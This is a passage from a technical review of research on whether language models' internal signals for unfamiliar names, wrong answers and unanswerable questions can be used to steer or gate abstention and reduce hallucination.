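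The researchers computed the refusal direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying its row by the final activation vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Adding a token's row to the activations therefore makes that token more likely. To get the refusal direction, they averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average of the rows for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

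They also built a second detecting direction from word lists, subtracting the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1" from the average for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. For the direction computed from activations, the cosine was −0.06, or about 93 degrees. Both angles are close to a right angle. For comparison, two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√2304, or 0.02, either positive or negative.

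The researchers contrast this with a formatting habit that is easy to control. When Gemma writes JSON, it normally surrounds the data with marks that display it as code. The difference between the output rows for an opening brace and for those marks gives a direction that both detects and controls the habit. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every reply, while none of 100 random directions did. In their view, a direction that detects a behavior also controls it for formatting, but not for hallucination.

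### The pull of the name

Galeone and colleagues think that the familiarity signal does not affect the answer because a tendency to copy the name overwhelms it. They used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation vector by the output matrix to see which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. At layer 25, for the question about Norlandia, the probability of "Nor", the first piece of the name, was about 99%. Removing the component along the detecting direction left that probability almost unchanged. The rest of the vector, which they attribute largely to copying, was typically about 12 times as large as that component.

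This account has several weaknesses. One twelfth of the vector's length is not especially small, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically carry about one forty-eighth. The rest of the vector was even more dominant for real entities, as the researchers acknowledge, so its dominance cannot by itself explain why the model fails on invented ones. A reply that begins with "Nor" could still be an abstention, such as "Norlandia is a fictional country", and the researchers report that invented answers most often begin with "The" or "In". An experiment that followed each reply to its end would show whether copying the name leads to invention more often than to abstention.

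### What an angle can show

The 0.12 is probably little more than a product of the word lists. "I" and "The" have the same role in both directions, and "It" has opposite roles. Suppose that the output rows of different words all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another. "I" and "The" would then each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product of the two directions, and "It" would subtract 0.05. The directions would have lengths of √(10/25) = 0.63 and √(8/16) = 0.71, so the cosine would be

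0.05 / (0.63 × 0.71) = 0.11.

Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and argue that this agreement rules out an artefact of word choice. But they used the same word lists for every model, so the shared words would produce a small positive cosine in all of them. The cosine was almost the same before and after Gemma's chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200), which shows that the training hardly changed the output rows for these words, but not that it left the link between familiarity and abstention unchanged.

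The same comparison suggests that training did affect that link. In the base model, real entities were 23 units further along the word-list direction than invented ones, as if the model were less sure of them. In the chat model, invented entities were 50 units further along it than real ones. The word-list direction therefore seems to reflect how the model is about to begin its reply more than whether it recognises the name, and chat training changed how the model responds to unfamiliar names.

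The direction computed from activations shares no words with the refusal direction, so the overlap cannot explain its cosine of −0.06. But a cosine near 0 is weak evidence against control, because formatting was easy to control even though its direction computed from activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction from the output matrix. Galeone and colleagues conclude from this that the angle does not predict whether steering will work.

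A familiarity direction can influence abstention without pointing towards refusal words, because later layers can read one direction and write another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for unfamiliar names help activate separate "can't answer" features. Similarly, Llama 3.2 1B declined the questions about invented entities and answered those about real ones, even though its cosine was 0.20. To do this, it must have used some information about which entities were invented. Galeone and colleagues take the result as evidence that detecting and acting are separate faculties, but they concede that this information must reach the answer by a route their directions do not capture.

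### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues also tried to bridge the gap by rotating the word-list detecting direction towards the refusal direction:

*d*(*θ*) = cos *θ* × *d*₁ + sin *θ* × *d*₂.

Here *d*₁ is the detecting direction, and *d*₂ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to *d*₁, rescaled to length 1. At 15 degrees, the weights on *d*₁ and *d*₂ are 0.97 and 0.26. A push of 15 units along the rotated direction moves the activations about 5.6 units along the refusal direction, compared with 1.8 without the rotation.

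They tested the rotated direction at this strength on 115 new questions. The subtle fakes are meant to use plausible institutions, dates or events, with no odd-sounding names to give them away, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

| Questions | Number | Measure | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes | 30 | Abstention | 40% | 73% |
| Subtle fakes | 30 | Abstention | 13% | 60% |
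| Well-known real facts | 25 | Right answers | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | Right answers | 100% | 95% |
| Real but invented-sounding names | 10 | Right answers | 60% | 60% |

Abstention on the subtle fakes rose from 4 questions to 18, and the model wrongly declined only 1 of the 55 real questions. This is a better trade-off than most steering experiments have achieved, but with so few questions, the actual false-refusal rate could be almost 10%. At a strength of 10, the model declined no real questions, but abstention on the subtle fakes rose only to 33%.

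It is unclear whether the rotation helped, because the test did not include the unrotated direction. The only direct comparison used 20 other invented entities. Abstention rose from 60% before steering to 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15-degree rotation, a difference of one question between the two. On another set, the unrotated direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% of 100 questions, with no false refusals on 50 real ones. The supposedly weak direction was therefore quite effective by itself.

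That is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems, because a direction built from the output row of "Unfortunately" can work by making that word more likely, without using the model's information about the name. It may still be useful in practice. The rotated direction raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on such questions from about 40% to 93%, with no false refusals among 15 real ones. The larger Gemma 2 9B resisted the same intervention.

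### Hazards in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in a different task. They gave language models 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients, 144 of which called for urgent action. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated these hazards from the harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of them, or 45%. The researchers then tried to correct the 79 misses by changing the model's activations.

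The most successful method added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones. Steering with autoencoder features changed none of these 144 results. In a separate model designed around readable medical concepts, steering with the relevant concepts did no better than steering with random ones.

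The probe picked up information about hazards, not only about where each case came from. Doctors wrote half of the cases for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real messages from patients. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 means that it put only about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case in the wrong order. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs in which doctors wrote both cases, the probe would still have ordered 93% of those correctly.

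It is less certain that the model fails to act on this knowledge. The researchers detected warnings by searching the replies for key phrases, and the search could miss advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "call your doctor". A better search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 recorded misses did contain a warning and needed no correction. The researchers derived the steering vector from the same faulty labels, so it may partly encode how a warning is worded. Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different quantity.

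The autoencoder result is also weak evidence. The researchers trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, all from the 400 test cases, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at each token. Such an autoencoder is hardly sparse, and its features are unlikely to separate concepts cleanly. The remaining negative result is important but covers one medical task, in which a simple vector helped somewhat and left most of the apparent errors in place.

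Neither study is evidence against a gate, because a gate does not need the model to use the signal. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that passes doubtful cases to a person. Galeone and colleagues tried a gate inside the model, which read one layer's contribution and adjusted the attention in later layers. None of the nine versions had any effect. They explain the failure by saying that a single layer's contribution differed by only about 0.01 between real and invented entities, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 7 units they attribute to each late layer elsewhere. A gate of the kind Brzezinka proposes can read the residual stream, which sums the contributions of all earlier layers.

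### When a model abstains on the wrong questions

A low abstention rate can mislead, because a model may answer a question even when its activations distinguish it as unanswerable. The SelfAware dataset contains 3,369 questions, about 30% of which have no settled answer, for instance because they are subjective or ask about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separates these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) of 97.4%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, so it seems to answer many that its activations distinguish as unanswerable.

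But Llama also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a slightly higher rate than on the unanswerable ones. Making it abstain more in general would not correct this. Its abstentions must depend mainly on something other than the property the probe detects.

Some of the 641 abstentions on answerable questions could be sensible, because the questions come from sources such as TriviaQA and Llama may not know the answers. The abstention rates are also rough, because a small language model classified the replies and the only check on it covered 15 examples. It could easily have counted a reply that discusses a philosophical question without settling it as an answer. The figures are good evidence that the probe's sorting of questions differs from the model's pattern of abstaining, but they only weakly support the claim that the model disregards its own ignorance when it answers.

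### Questions that differ only in the name

Itai and colleagues provide the best reply to the sceptics. They computed a familiarity direction in Qwen3-4B in two ways. The first used their matched pairs, which differ only in whether the name is real or invented. The second took real questions from one dataset and fictional questions from another, so the questions also differed in style and subject. Each direction was a difference in means over 64 pairs, and they tested both on the same 128 new pairs.

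The direction from matched pairs raised abstention when added and lowered it when subtracted. The direction from separate datasets had a consistently smaller effect. Random directions had no systematic effect, so the result does not come from just any disturbance to the model. The effects were nearly the same whether Qwen3-4B's written reasoning was on or off.

If the familiar and unfamiliar questions also differ in wording, the difference between their mean activations can give a direction that separates them perfectly but steers the model badly. Suppose this difference has one part due to familiarity and another, at right angles to it and three times as long, due to wording. Both parts separate the two groups, so a probe would do very well. But if a researcher adds 16 units along the combined direction, the activations move only about 5 units (16 × 1/√10) along the familiarity part and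 about 15 along the wording part, which could even push the model towards answering. Galeone and colleagues suspect a similar problem, since they write that their activation-based direction captured differences in the structure of the prompts.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the disagreement. In Qwen3-4B, steering worked best in the middle layers, and the strongest familiarity direction came from layer 19 of 36. Galeone and colleagues steered with their word lists at layers 20 to 25 of 26, where few layers remain to turn information about a name into a decision to abstain, and steering has to act more directly on the choice of words. In Qwen3-4B, steering works in roughly the layers where real and invented names are most clearly separated, so detection and control are more closely linked than the sceptics suggest.

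The experiment also shows that a direction can affect whether a model admits uncertainty even when it is at a wide angle to the familiarity direction. Itai and colleagues computed another direction from harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine with the familiarity direction was only 0.19, about the same as in the sceptics' models. Yet subtracting it at layer 19 could make Qwen3-4B invent an actress for a nonexistent film character, when the unsteered model had said it was uncertain.

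This reply also has limits. Itai and colleagues tested the directions on questions built the same way as those used to compute them. Their main results come from one model, although they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. Mismatched datasets weakened steering in their experiment but did not reverse it, so the mismatch does not fully explain why the sceptics' direction increased invention.

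The reversal does not seem to be a fixed property of Gemma 2 2B. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* tested a difference in means between known and unknown entities in the same model, at layer 15 and at the last token of the name. Instead of adding a large vector, the researchers paired each known entity with an unknown one and exchanged their readings along the direction. If *r* has length 1 and *q* is the other entity's reading, the new activation vector is

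*h′* = *h* + (*q* − *r* · *h*) *r*.

The reading becomes *q*, a value that occurs naturally, and everything at right angles to *r* stays the same. The table gives the resulting abstention rates.

| Model | Known entity, unchanged | Known entity with an "unknown" reading | Unknown entity, unchanged | Unknown entity with a "known" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) | 30% | 38% | 58% | 41% |
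| Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) | 30% | 70% | 75% | 72% |

In Gemma, giving a known entity an "unknown" reading made the model abstain more, and giving an unknown entity a "known" reading made it abstain less. In Llama, the first exchange was almost enough to make the model treat a known entity as unknown, but the second had little effect. Llama may hold the same information in several places, so when it is replaced in one, the others still support abstention.

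The sceptics have a point about single autoencoder features. When the researchers swapped the values of the two Gemma features found by Ferrando and colleagues, abstention did not clearly change. They also found that accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name rather than a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole activation vector at the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

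### Choosing a direction by what it does

If a detecting direction may or may not control abstention, a researcher can simply test many and keep the one that does. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, took this approach with questions about a short passage, some of which the passage does not answer. They computed a difference in means at every layer and at several positions after the question, then added each candidate to the activations on separate questions. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if necessary. They could therefore score each direction by the average of

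ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", and keep the direction with the highest score.

The winning direction also detected unanswerable questions well. On new questions from its source dataset, it caught 84% of the unanswerable ones in Llama 3 8B and 82% in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 87% and 86% for a trained probe. On other datasets, the probe's detection rate fell by 30% on average and the direction's by only 7%. Adding the direction at sufficient strength made the models abstain in about 96% of cases.

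Galeone and colleagues suggest testing whether a behaviour is steerable by checking whether the direction that controls it also detects it. Their refusal direction did poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.7 for invented entities. The directions found by Lavi and colleagues pass the test, but their task was detecting that a passage lacks an answer, which is different from detecting a gap in the model's own memory. Their prompt had also already given the model a word for abstaining.

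Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extended the approach to several kinds of unanswerable question. They computed one direction for passages that lack the answer, another for mathematics problems that have no solution and another for questions with false premises. They then used singular value decomposition, which here finds the single direction *v* that maximises

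(*d*₁ · *v*)² + (*d*₂ · *v*)² + (*d*₃ · *v*)²,

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the three directions, each rescaled to length 1. The result is the direction that the three have most in common.

The researchers added the steering vector while Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered TriviaQA questions, which they had not used to compute it. With steering, the models abstained on 88 to 93% of the questions they had answered without it. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person.

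This is clear evidence of control across three model families, but the control is imprecise. All of these questions had answers, yet steering made the models respond that they didn't know them, or even that no answer existed.

### When the prompt blocks the effect

A direction can also control abstention under one prompt and fail under another. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models that answer questions about videos, using a benchmark of 1,404 pairs of simulated physical scenes. In each pair, one scene allows a definite answer and the other has a small change that rules one out. For example, a wall hides a collision, or the video stops before tumbling dice come to rest.

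Linear probes separated the two versions in Qwen3-VL-8B, and a probe trained on one kind of scene or question worked on others with an AUROC of up to 0.91. The probes worked about as well when the model had confidently invented an outcome. The researchers then used the difference in means at layer 20 for one kind of item to steer the model on another kind, with 50 pairs for each combination.

Under a standard prompt that did not mention abstention, steering the model strongly towards "unanswerable" raised abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%. Under a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, the same steering raised it from 11% to 54%. The steering directions came from activations under a prompt without that instruction. The model therefore had the relevant information under both prompts, but steering increased abstention substantially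 only when the prompt included the instruction.

The standard prompt did not block the opposite effect. Pushing the unanswerable items towards "answerable" lowered abstention from 10% to 4%. In this model, then, the standard prompt specifically prevented steering from adding abstentions. Other models behaved differently:

| Model | Abstention on answerable items, standard prompt | Abstention on answerable items, guided prompt |
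|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

The prompt blocked the effect almost completely in Qwen, partly in Gemma and not at all in LLaVA. Steering experiments that report strong control may therefore have succeeded partly because of their prompts. Unlike a user asking an ordinary question, Kumaran and colleagues offered abstention as a numbered option and recommended it, and Lavi and colleagues supplied the word for it.

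Pramono and colleagues steered the model towards abstention only on answerable items and towards answering only on unanswerable ones. This tests whether the direction has an effect, but it means that every abstention steering added was a mistake. The guided prompt alone raised abstention on the unanswerable items from 10% to 67%, with a loss of 11% on the answerable ones. An engineer using Qwen3-VL-8B would do better to start with that prompt. The benchmark asks about what a video shows, and the results could differ for recalled facts.

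### An experiment that would decide

The two sides' main results come from different models, questions and layers, so a decisive experiment would have to use the same ones for both. Researchers could take Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B and write several hundred pairs of questions that differ only in the name. They could use half of the pairs to compute the directions and choose the layer, then test on the other half, which would have new names and sentence patterns. The names should include real but obscure ones, because a model could otherwise succeed by recognising odd spellings.

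They would then compare at least four directions in each model: a familiarity direction from the matched pairs, one from mismatched questions like those the sceptics used, the refusal direction from the output matrix and a random one. For each pair, they would swap the readings along the direction, as in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, so that each activation receives a reading that occurs naturally. They would repeat this at every layer, under a plain prompt and under one that permits "I don't know". A language model would classify the full replies without being told which version it was given, because a first token such as "Nor" could begin either an invention or an abstention.

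About 400 test pairs would be enough, since that number in Llama 3.1 8B gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for the estimated effect of giving known entities an "unknown" reading. Researchers should also replace the reading at several layers and positions at once, because the Llama result suggests that a change in one place can fail because copies of the information remain elsewhere.

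If the sceptics are right, the direction from matched pairs will separate real from invented names almost perfectly but change how often the model abstains no more than a random direction does, while the refusal direction will change it substantially. If their opponents are right, giving a real name an "unknown" reading will reproduce much of the natural difference in abstention between real and invented names, and the direction from mismatched questions will do worse. The results so far favour the opponents. The sceptics' strong claim would hold only if the matched direction failed in both models, at every layer and under both prompts.

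## Whether the signal marks unfamiliar names, wrong answers or unanswerable questions

A steering direction, a trained layer or a gate can prevent only the errors that its signal distinguishes from right answers, even if it fully controls abstention. Most of the signals described so far mark familiarity, so they help against invented biographies but are a poor guide to errors about famous people. Those errors call for other signals or an outside source.

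A signal might measure whether a name is familiar, whether an answer is correct, or whether a question is answerable. The name in "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?" is unfamiliar because it is invented. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong answer, in which a model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The name is familiar and the question has a true answer, Honolulu. Correctness can even change from one sampled answer to the next, as it does on the borderline questions that CASAL's training left out. "Why did Barack Obama move the US capital to Chicago?" is unanswerable because its premise is false. No direct answer could be true, however many facts about Obama the model has learned.

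Unfamiliar names, wrong answers and unanswerable questions overlap. A question about an invented person is also unanswerable, and most answers about obscure people are wrong. A detector can therefore do well on a test of one property by detecting another.

### Errors about famous athletes

Looking only at famous names is one way to separate correctness from familiarity. Brzezinka had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade the Bielik models' five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. The strict grader checked only factual correctness. The lenient grader required the right person and sport and no invented major achievements, but allowed omissions and answers that ran into the length limit. An athlete passed if all five answers did.

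| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | Famous athletes passed, lenient | Famous athletes passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.99 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 16 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 24 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 33 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The probe recognises famous names equally well in the smallest and largest models, but the number of athletes who pass the lenient standard rises from 6 in the smallest to 33 in the largest. A familiarity gate on the smallest model could therefore let it answer questions about all 42 famous names, although for 36 of them at least one answer in five would be unacceptable.

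Brzezinka then tested whether the activations could pick out the 9 athletes who failed the lenient standard in the largest model. Dispersion had an AUROC of 0.68, which is barely better than chance for the best result from 50 layers and two statistics. When the labels were shuffled in the larger comparison of famous and invented athletes, the same search reached about 0.71 in one run out of twenty. The best layer was also one of the first, where the model has hardly begun to process the question.

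The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.93 on the same task, which Brzezinka calls "suggestive", but the figure is fragile because it rests on only nine failures and 33 successes. Moving one failure from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by 0.11. When Brzezinka required only four acceptable answers out of five, which left five failures, the probe fell to 0.81. A run with shuffled labels had reached 0.87. In the smallest model, an even looser standard divided the athletes almost equally, and the probe scored only 0.58.

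### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy takes a different approach and looks at the answers. The software samples several answers to the same question, and another model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group *k* contains a share *sₖ* of the answers, the score is

*H* = −Σ *sₖ* ln *sₖ*.

If three out of five answers call someone a footballer, one a boxer and one a ski jumper, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and *H* is 0.95. *H* is 0 if all five agree and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five differ. Differences in wording alone do not raise *H*.

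On the Bielik models, semantic entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below dispersion. It did better at separating right from wrong answers, with 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The smallest model got no athlete fully right under the strict standard. Dispersion seems to show the reverse pattern, but its 0.68 for right versus wrong answers covers only the 42 famous athletes, while semantic entropy's scores cover all 126. If every obscure and invented athlete counts as an error, they make up 84 of the largest model's 107 errors. Part of the 0.87 could therefore come from separating familiar from unfamiliar names.

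The follow-up study is a fairer test because its methods predict errors about real names only. Semantic entropy scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on all four models. The familiarity probe scored slightly lower than semantic entropy on Bielik-11B (0.76 against 0.81) and higher on Qwen3-14B (0.91 against 0.81), although Qwen's answers were mostly right for only 7 of the 240 names. The best method's lead over the next best was not statistically significant on any model. The probe's score of 0.41 on Gemma-4-12B is uninformative because the grader usually counted refusals as correct.

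Familiarity thus predicts errors fairly well when the names range from famous to almost unknown. Brzezinka found that it still helped predict errors after controlling for how often people viewed each name's page on Polish Wikipedia. Bielik-11B got 6% of its answers right for the least-viewed tenth of names and 68% for the most-viewed tenth, so 32% of its answers were wrong even for the most-viewed names.

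### Why familiar names hide mistakes

Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation for these errors. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences, such as the one about Obama's birthplace, and it got 3,506 right. They then blocked attention from the name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did. They found 1,406 of these and called the other 7,381 wrong answers unassociated hallucinations.

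A linear probe at the last token separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones. The model seems to retrieve "Chicago" by much the same process as a true fact about Obama, so the activations contain little that marks the error. Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers selected the associated errors. But associated errors also behaved like right answers when the researchers disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which had played no part in the selection.

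Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to abstain on unassociated errors and keep its right answers. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had originally got right. The training therefore did not separate wrong answers from right ones among answers that depend strongly on the name. Training on associated errors instead raised abstention on them to only 33%.

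Associated errors are concentrated among popular names, but even there, unassociated errors are more common. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. It is unclear how many of the unassociated errors in this group a probe would catch. Name popularity alone separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so much of the probe's AUROC of 0.93 could come from detecting obscure names.

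Larger models still make errors about well-known subjects. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 79% of what OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced about the most popular entities was correct, only slightly more than the 76% for the least popular. Popularity had more effect on coverage, which rose from 24% of the known facts for the least popular entities to 39% for the most popular.

### Answer confidence and answerability

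In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured correctness and answerability on the same questions. The main test used five models and up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, the dataset on which Llama's abstentions had so little relation to its probe. Wagner fitted one classifier to the model's confidence in its answer, using the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token, and another, a linear probe, to the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUROCs of both classifiers.

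| Signal and property | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, for correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answer confidence, for answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations, for correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations, for answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

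In the two smallest models, answer confidence predicts whether an answer is correct, and the activations predict whether the question is answerable. In the three larger models, the activations predict correctness at least as well as answer confidence does. Answer confidence is a poor guide to answerability at every size. The correctness figures are rough, since the models got only 28 to 42% of the answerable questions right.

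An answerability probe also misses ordinary mistakes. Wagner trained one only on unanswerable questions and questions the model had answered correctly, then tested it on questions the model had answered incorrectly. The probe scored these as answerable, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. A gate built on this probe would let most wrong answers through.

The near-perfect results for answerability depend heavily on the dataset. A classifier that used only the words of each SelfAware question scored 0.87. Wagner repeated the test on 1,000 questions, half with a false premise, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On these questions, the word-only classifier scored 0.59, the probes 0.69 to 0.73, and a difference in means 0.74 to 0.78. Answer confidence was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether a premise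 was false scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. The activations contain some information about false premises, but far less than the SelfAware results suggest.

This information can still improve a model's replies. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When Wagner's prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When only the 35% of questions selected by the probe got this instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges that are justified rises from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling in precision that Wagner describes. About a quarter of the questions in the full dataset have a false premise, and at that rate half of the challenges would still be mistaken.

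Since each signal misses cases the other catches, Wagner also tried a rule that answers only if both answerability and answer confidence exceed their thresholds. Wagner aimed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. On a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, the rule kept 12 of 16 right answers (75%), compared with 5 for a threshold on answer confidence alone. The 75% was somewhat lucky, since the rule kept 59% on average over 100 random divisions of the data. A single score trained on both signals kept 13 right answers, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining the signals and does not require separate thresholds.

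### Errors with the right answer in reach

Detecting an error does not always make abstention the best response. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for errors that a model made although the right answer was available. For short questions, a chat model usually begins its answer with the first token. The researchers collected the first tokens of every accepted form of the right answer and added up their probabilities:

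*P* = Σ (probability of each token that begins an accepted answer).

They called an error a commitment failure if *P* was at least 0.2. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and with other forms *P* came to 0.50. But "Mos" had 0.31, more than any one of these, so the model began a wrong answer. If the software had added up the probabilities by meaning before choosing, it would have chosen the right answer. Abstaining would have prevented the error but left the model's knowledge unused.

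Across nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, commitment failures made up 16 to 47% of the errors, and the share grew with model size. These figures greatly overstate how often the model had the answer, because in about 80% of the cases it chose a token that begins the right answer and then continued with something else. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" does not show that it was close to naming Smith. The model chose a wrong first token despite a high *P* in only 3 to 10% of all errors (170 of 1,659 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama).

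Even among these cases, combining different forms of the answer would mostly help the smaller models. In the largest chat models, nearly all the probability of the right answer was on one token, and the wrong token was on average about one and a half times as probable as all the right ones combined, so the right answer was the model's second choice. Abstaining there is better than giving the wrong answer, although a search would be better still. *HACK* (2025) describes similar errors in experiments that changed the prompt to induce wrong answers to questions the model had the knowledge to answer.

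### Probes that predict correctness

More sophisticated probes may detect more than familiarity. Wagner's probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger models, and the attention probe described earlier reached 0.86 on one dataset. But a probe could achieve such scores just by recognising difficult questions, which a model is more likely to get wrong.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this explanation unusually carefully. Kirin gave logic puzzles to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and read the activations over the first 48 tokens of its written reasoning, using only replies that had not stated an answer by that point. A probe on these activations predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token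 probabilities.

Difficulty explained much of this result. On 1,164 new puzzles, a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, scored 0.68, the same as the activations. Using both raised the score to 0.73, but that gain could be due to chance. Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty.

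However, that information was also available in the text. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens ranked the right answer higher in 75% of the pairs. Both the probe and the classifier seem to have detected signs that the model was about to commit to an answer too soon. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked the right answer higher in only 53% of the pairs, which is consistent with chance.

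For abstention, the comparison with sampling matters more. Kirin's baseline used the agreement, length and probabilities of four finished answers per puzzle, along with facts about the puzzle. Adding the probe's score to it changed the average error rate over all levels of coverage by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.0014 to 0.0005. The probe contained a little information that agreement lacks. Among 1,855 answers that no other sample contradicted, it separated the 36 wrong ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69, but those 36 were too few to affect the overall result.

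The probe's advantage is therefore that it works early, before the model has written four complete answers. The result is weak support for a gate on factual questions, because the model had already written 48 tokens by then and the task tested logic, not recall. The study also adds to the evidence that detection does not always allow control. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently raised the share of right answers.

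### Which errors each signal can prevent

A familiarity score is the best choice for the question about Roman Lewandowicz, but it would let both questions about Obama through. An answerability probe might catch the one about moving the capital, but on natural questions it would either miss many false premises or block many sound questions.

Software can catch the wrong birthplace more easily when the model's answers vary. If the model answers Honolulu three times and Chicago twice, semantic entropy reflects the disagreement, and a majority vote recovers the right answer. If it answers Chicago all five times, semantic entropy is zero, and probes have been unreliable on such errors, so the software has to check the answer against a document.

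It is not yet known whether a score taken during prefill can predict errors about familiar names. Researchers could test this with pairs of questions about the same famous person, one that the model reliably gets right and one that it reliably gets wrong. The name is equally familiar in both, so a score that measured only familiarity would rank the question the model gets right higher in only about half of the pairs. If birthplaces are easier for the model than universities, a score could also separate the questions by topic alone. To rule this out, each pair with a right birthplace and a wrong university would need to be matched with a pair about another person where the reverse is true.

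With 400 pairs, each about a different person, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The probe's training data should contain none of these people. If the probe ranked the right answer higher in clearly more than half of the pairs, the researchers could test whether it also detects errors when all the samples give the same wrong answer. If it did, a prefill gate could prevent some of the mistakes that sampling misses. If the probe ranked the right answer higher in only about half of the pairs, a gate for questions about famous people would have to rely on sampling or documents.

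## Whether abstention can rise without losing correct answers

We have to count the correct answers a method loses as well as the false ones it prevents, because a model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless. Steering every prompt with equal strength loses many correct answers. Steering only when the model's activations indicate a need for it loses far fewer, although in several tests a plain instruction to abstain did as well or better.

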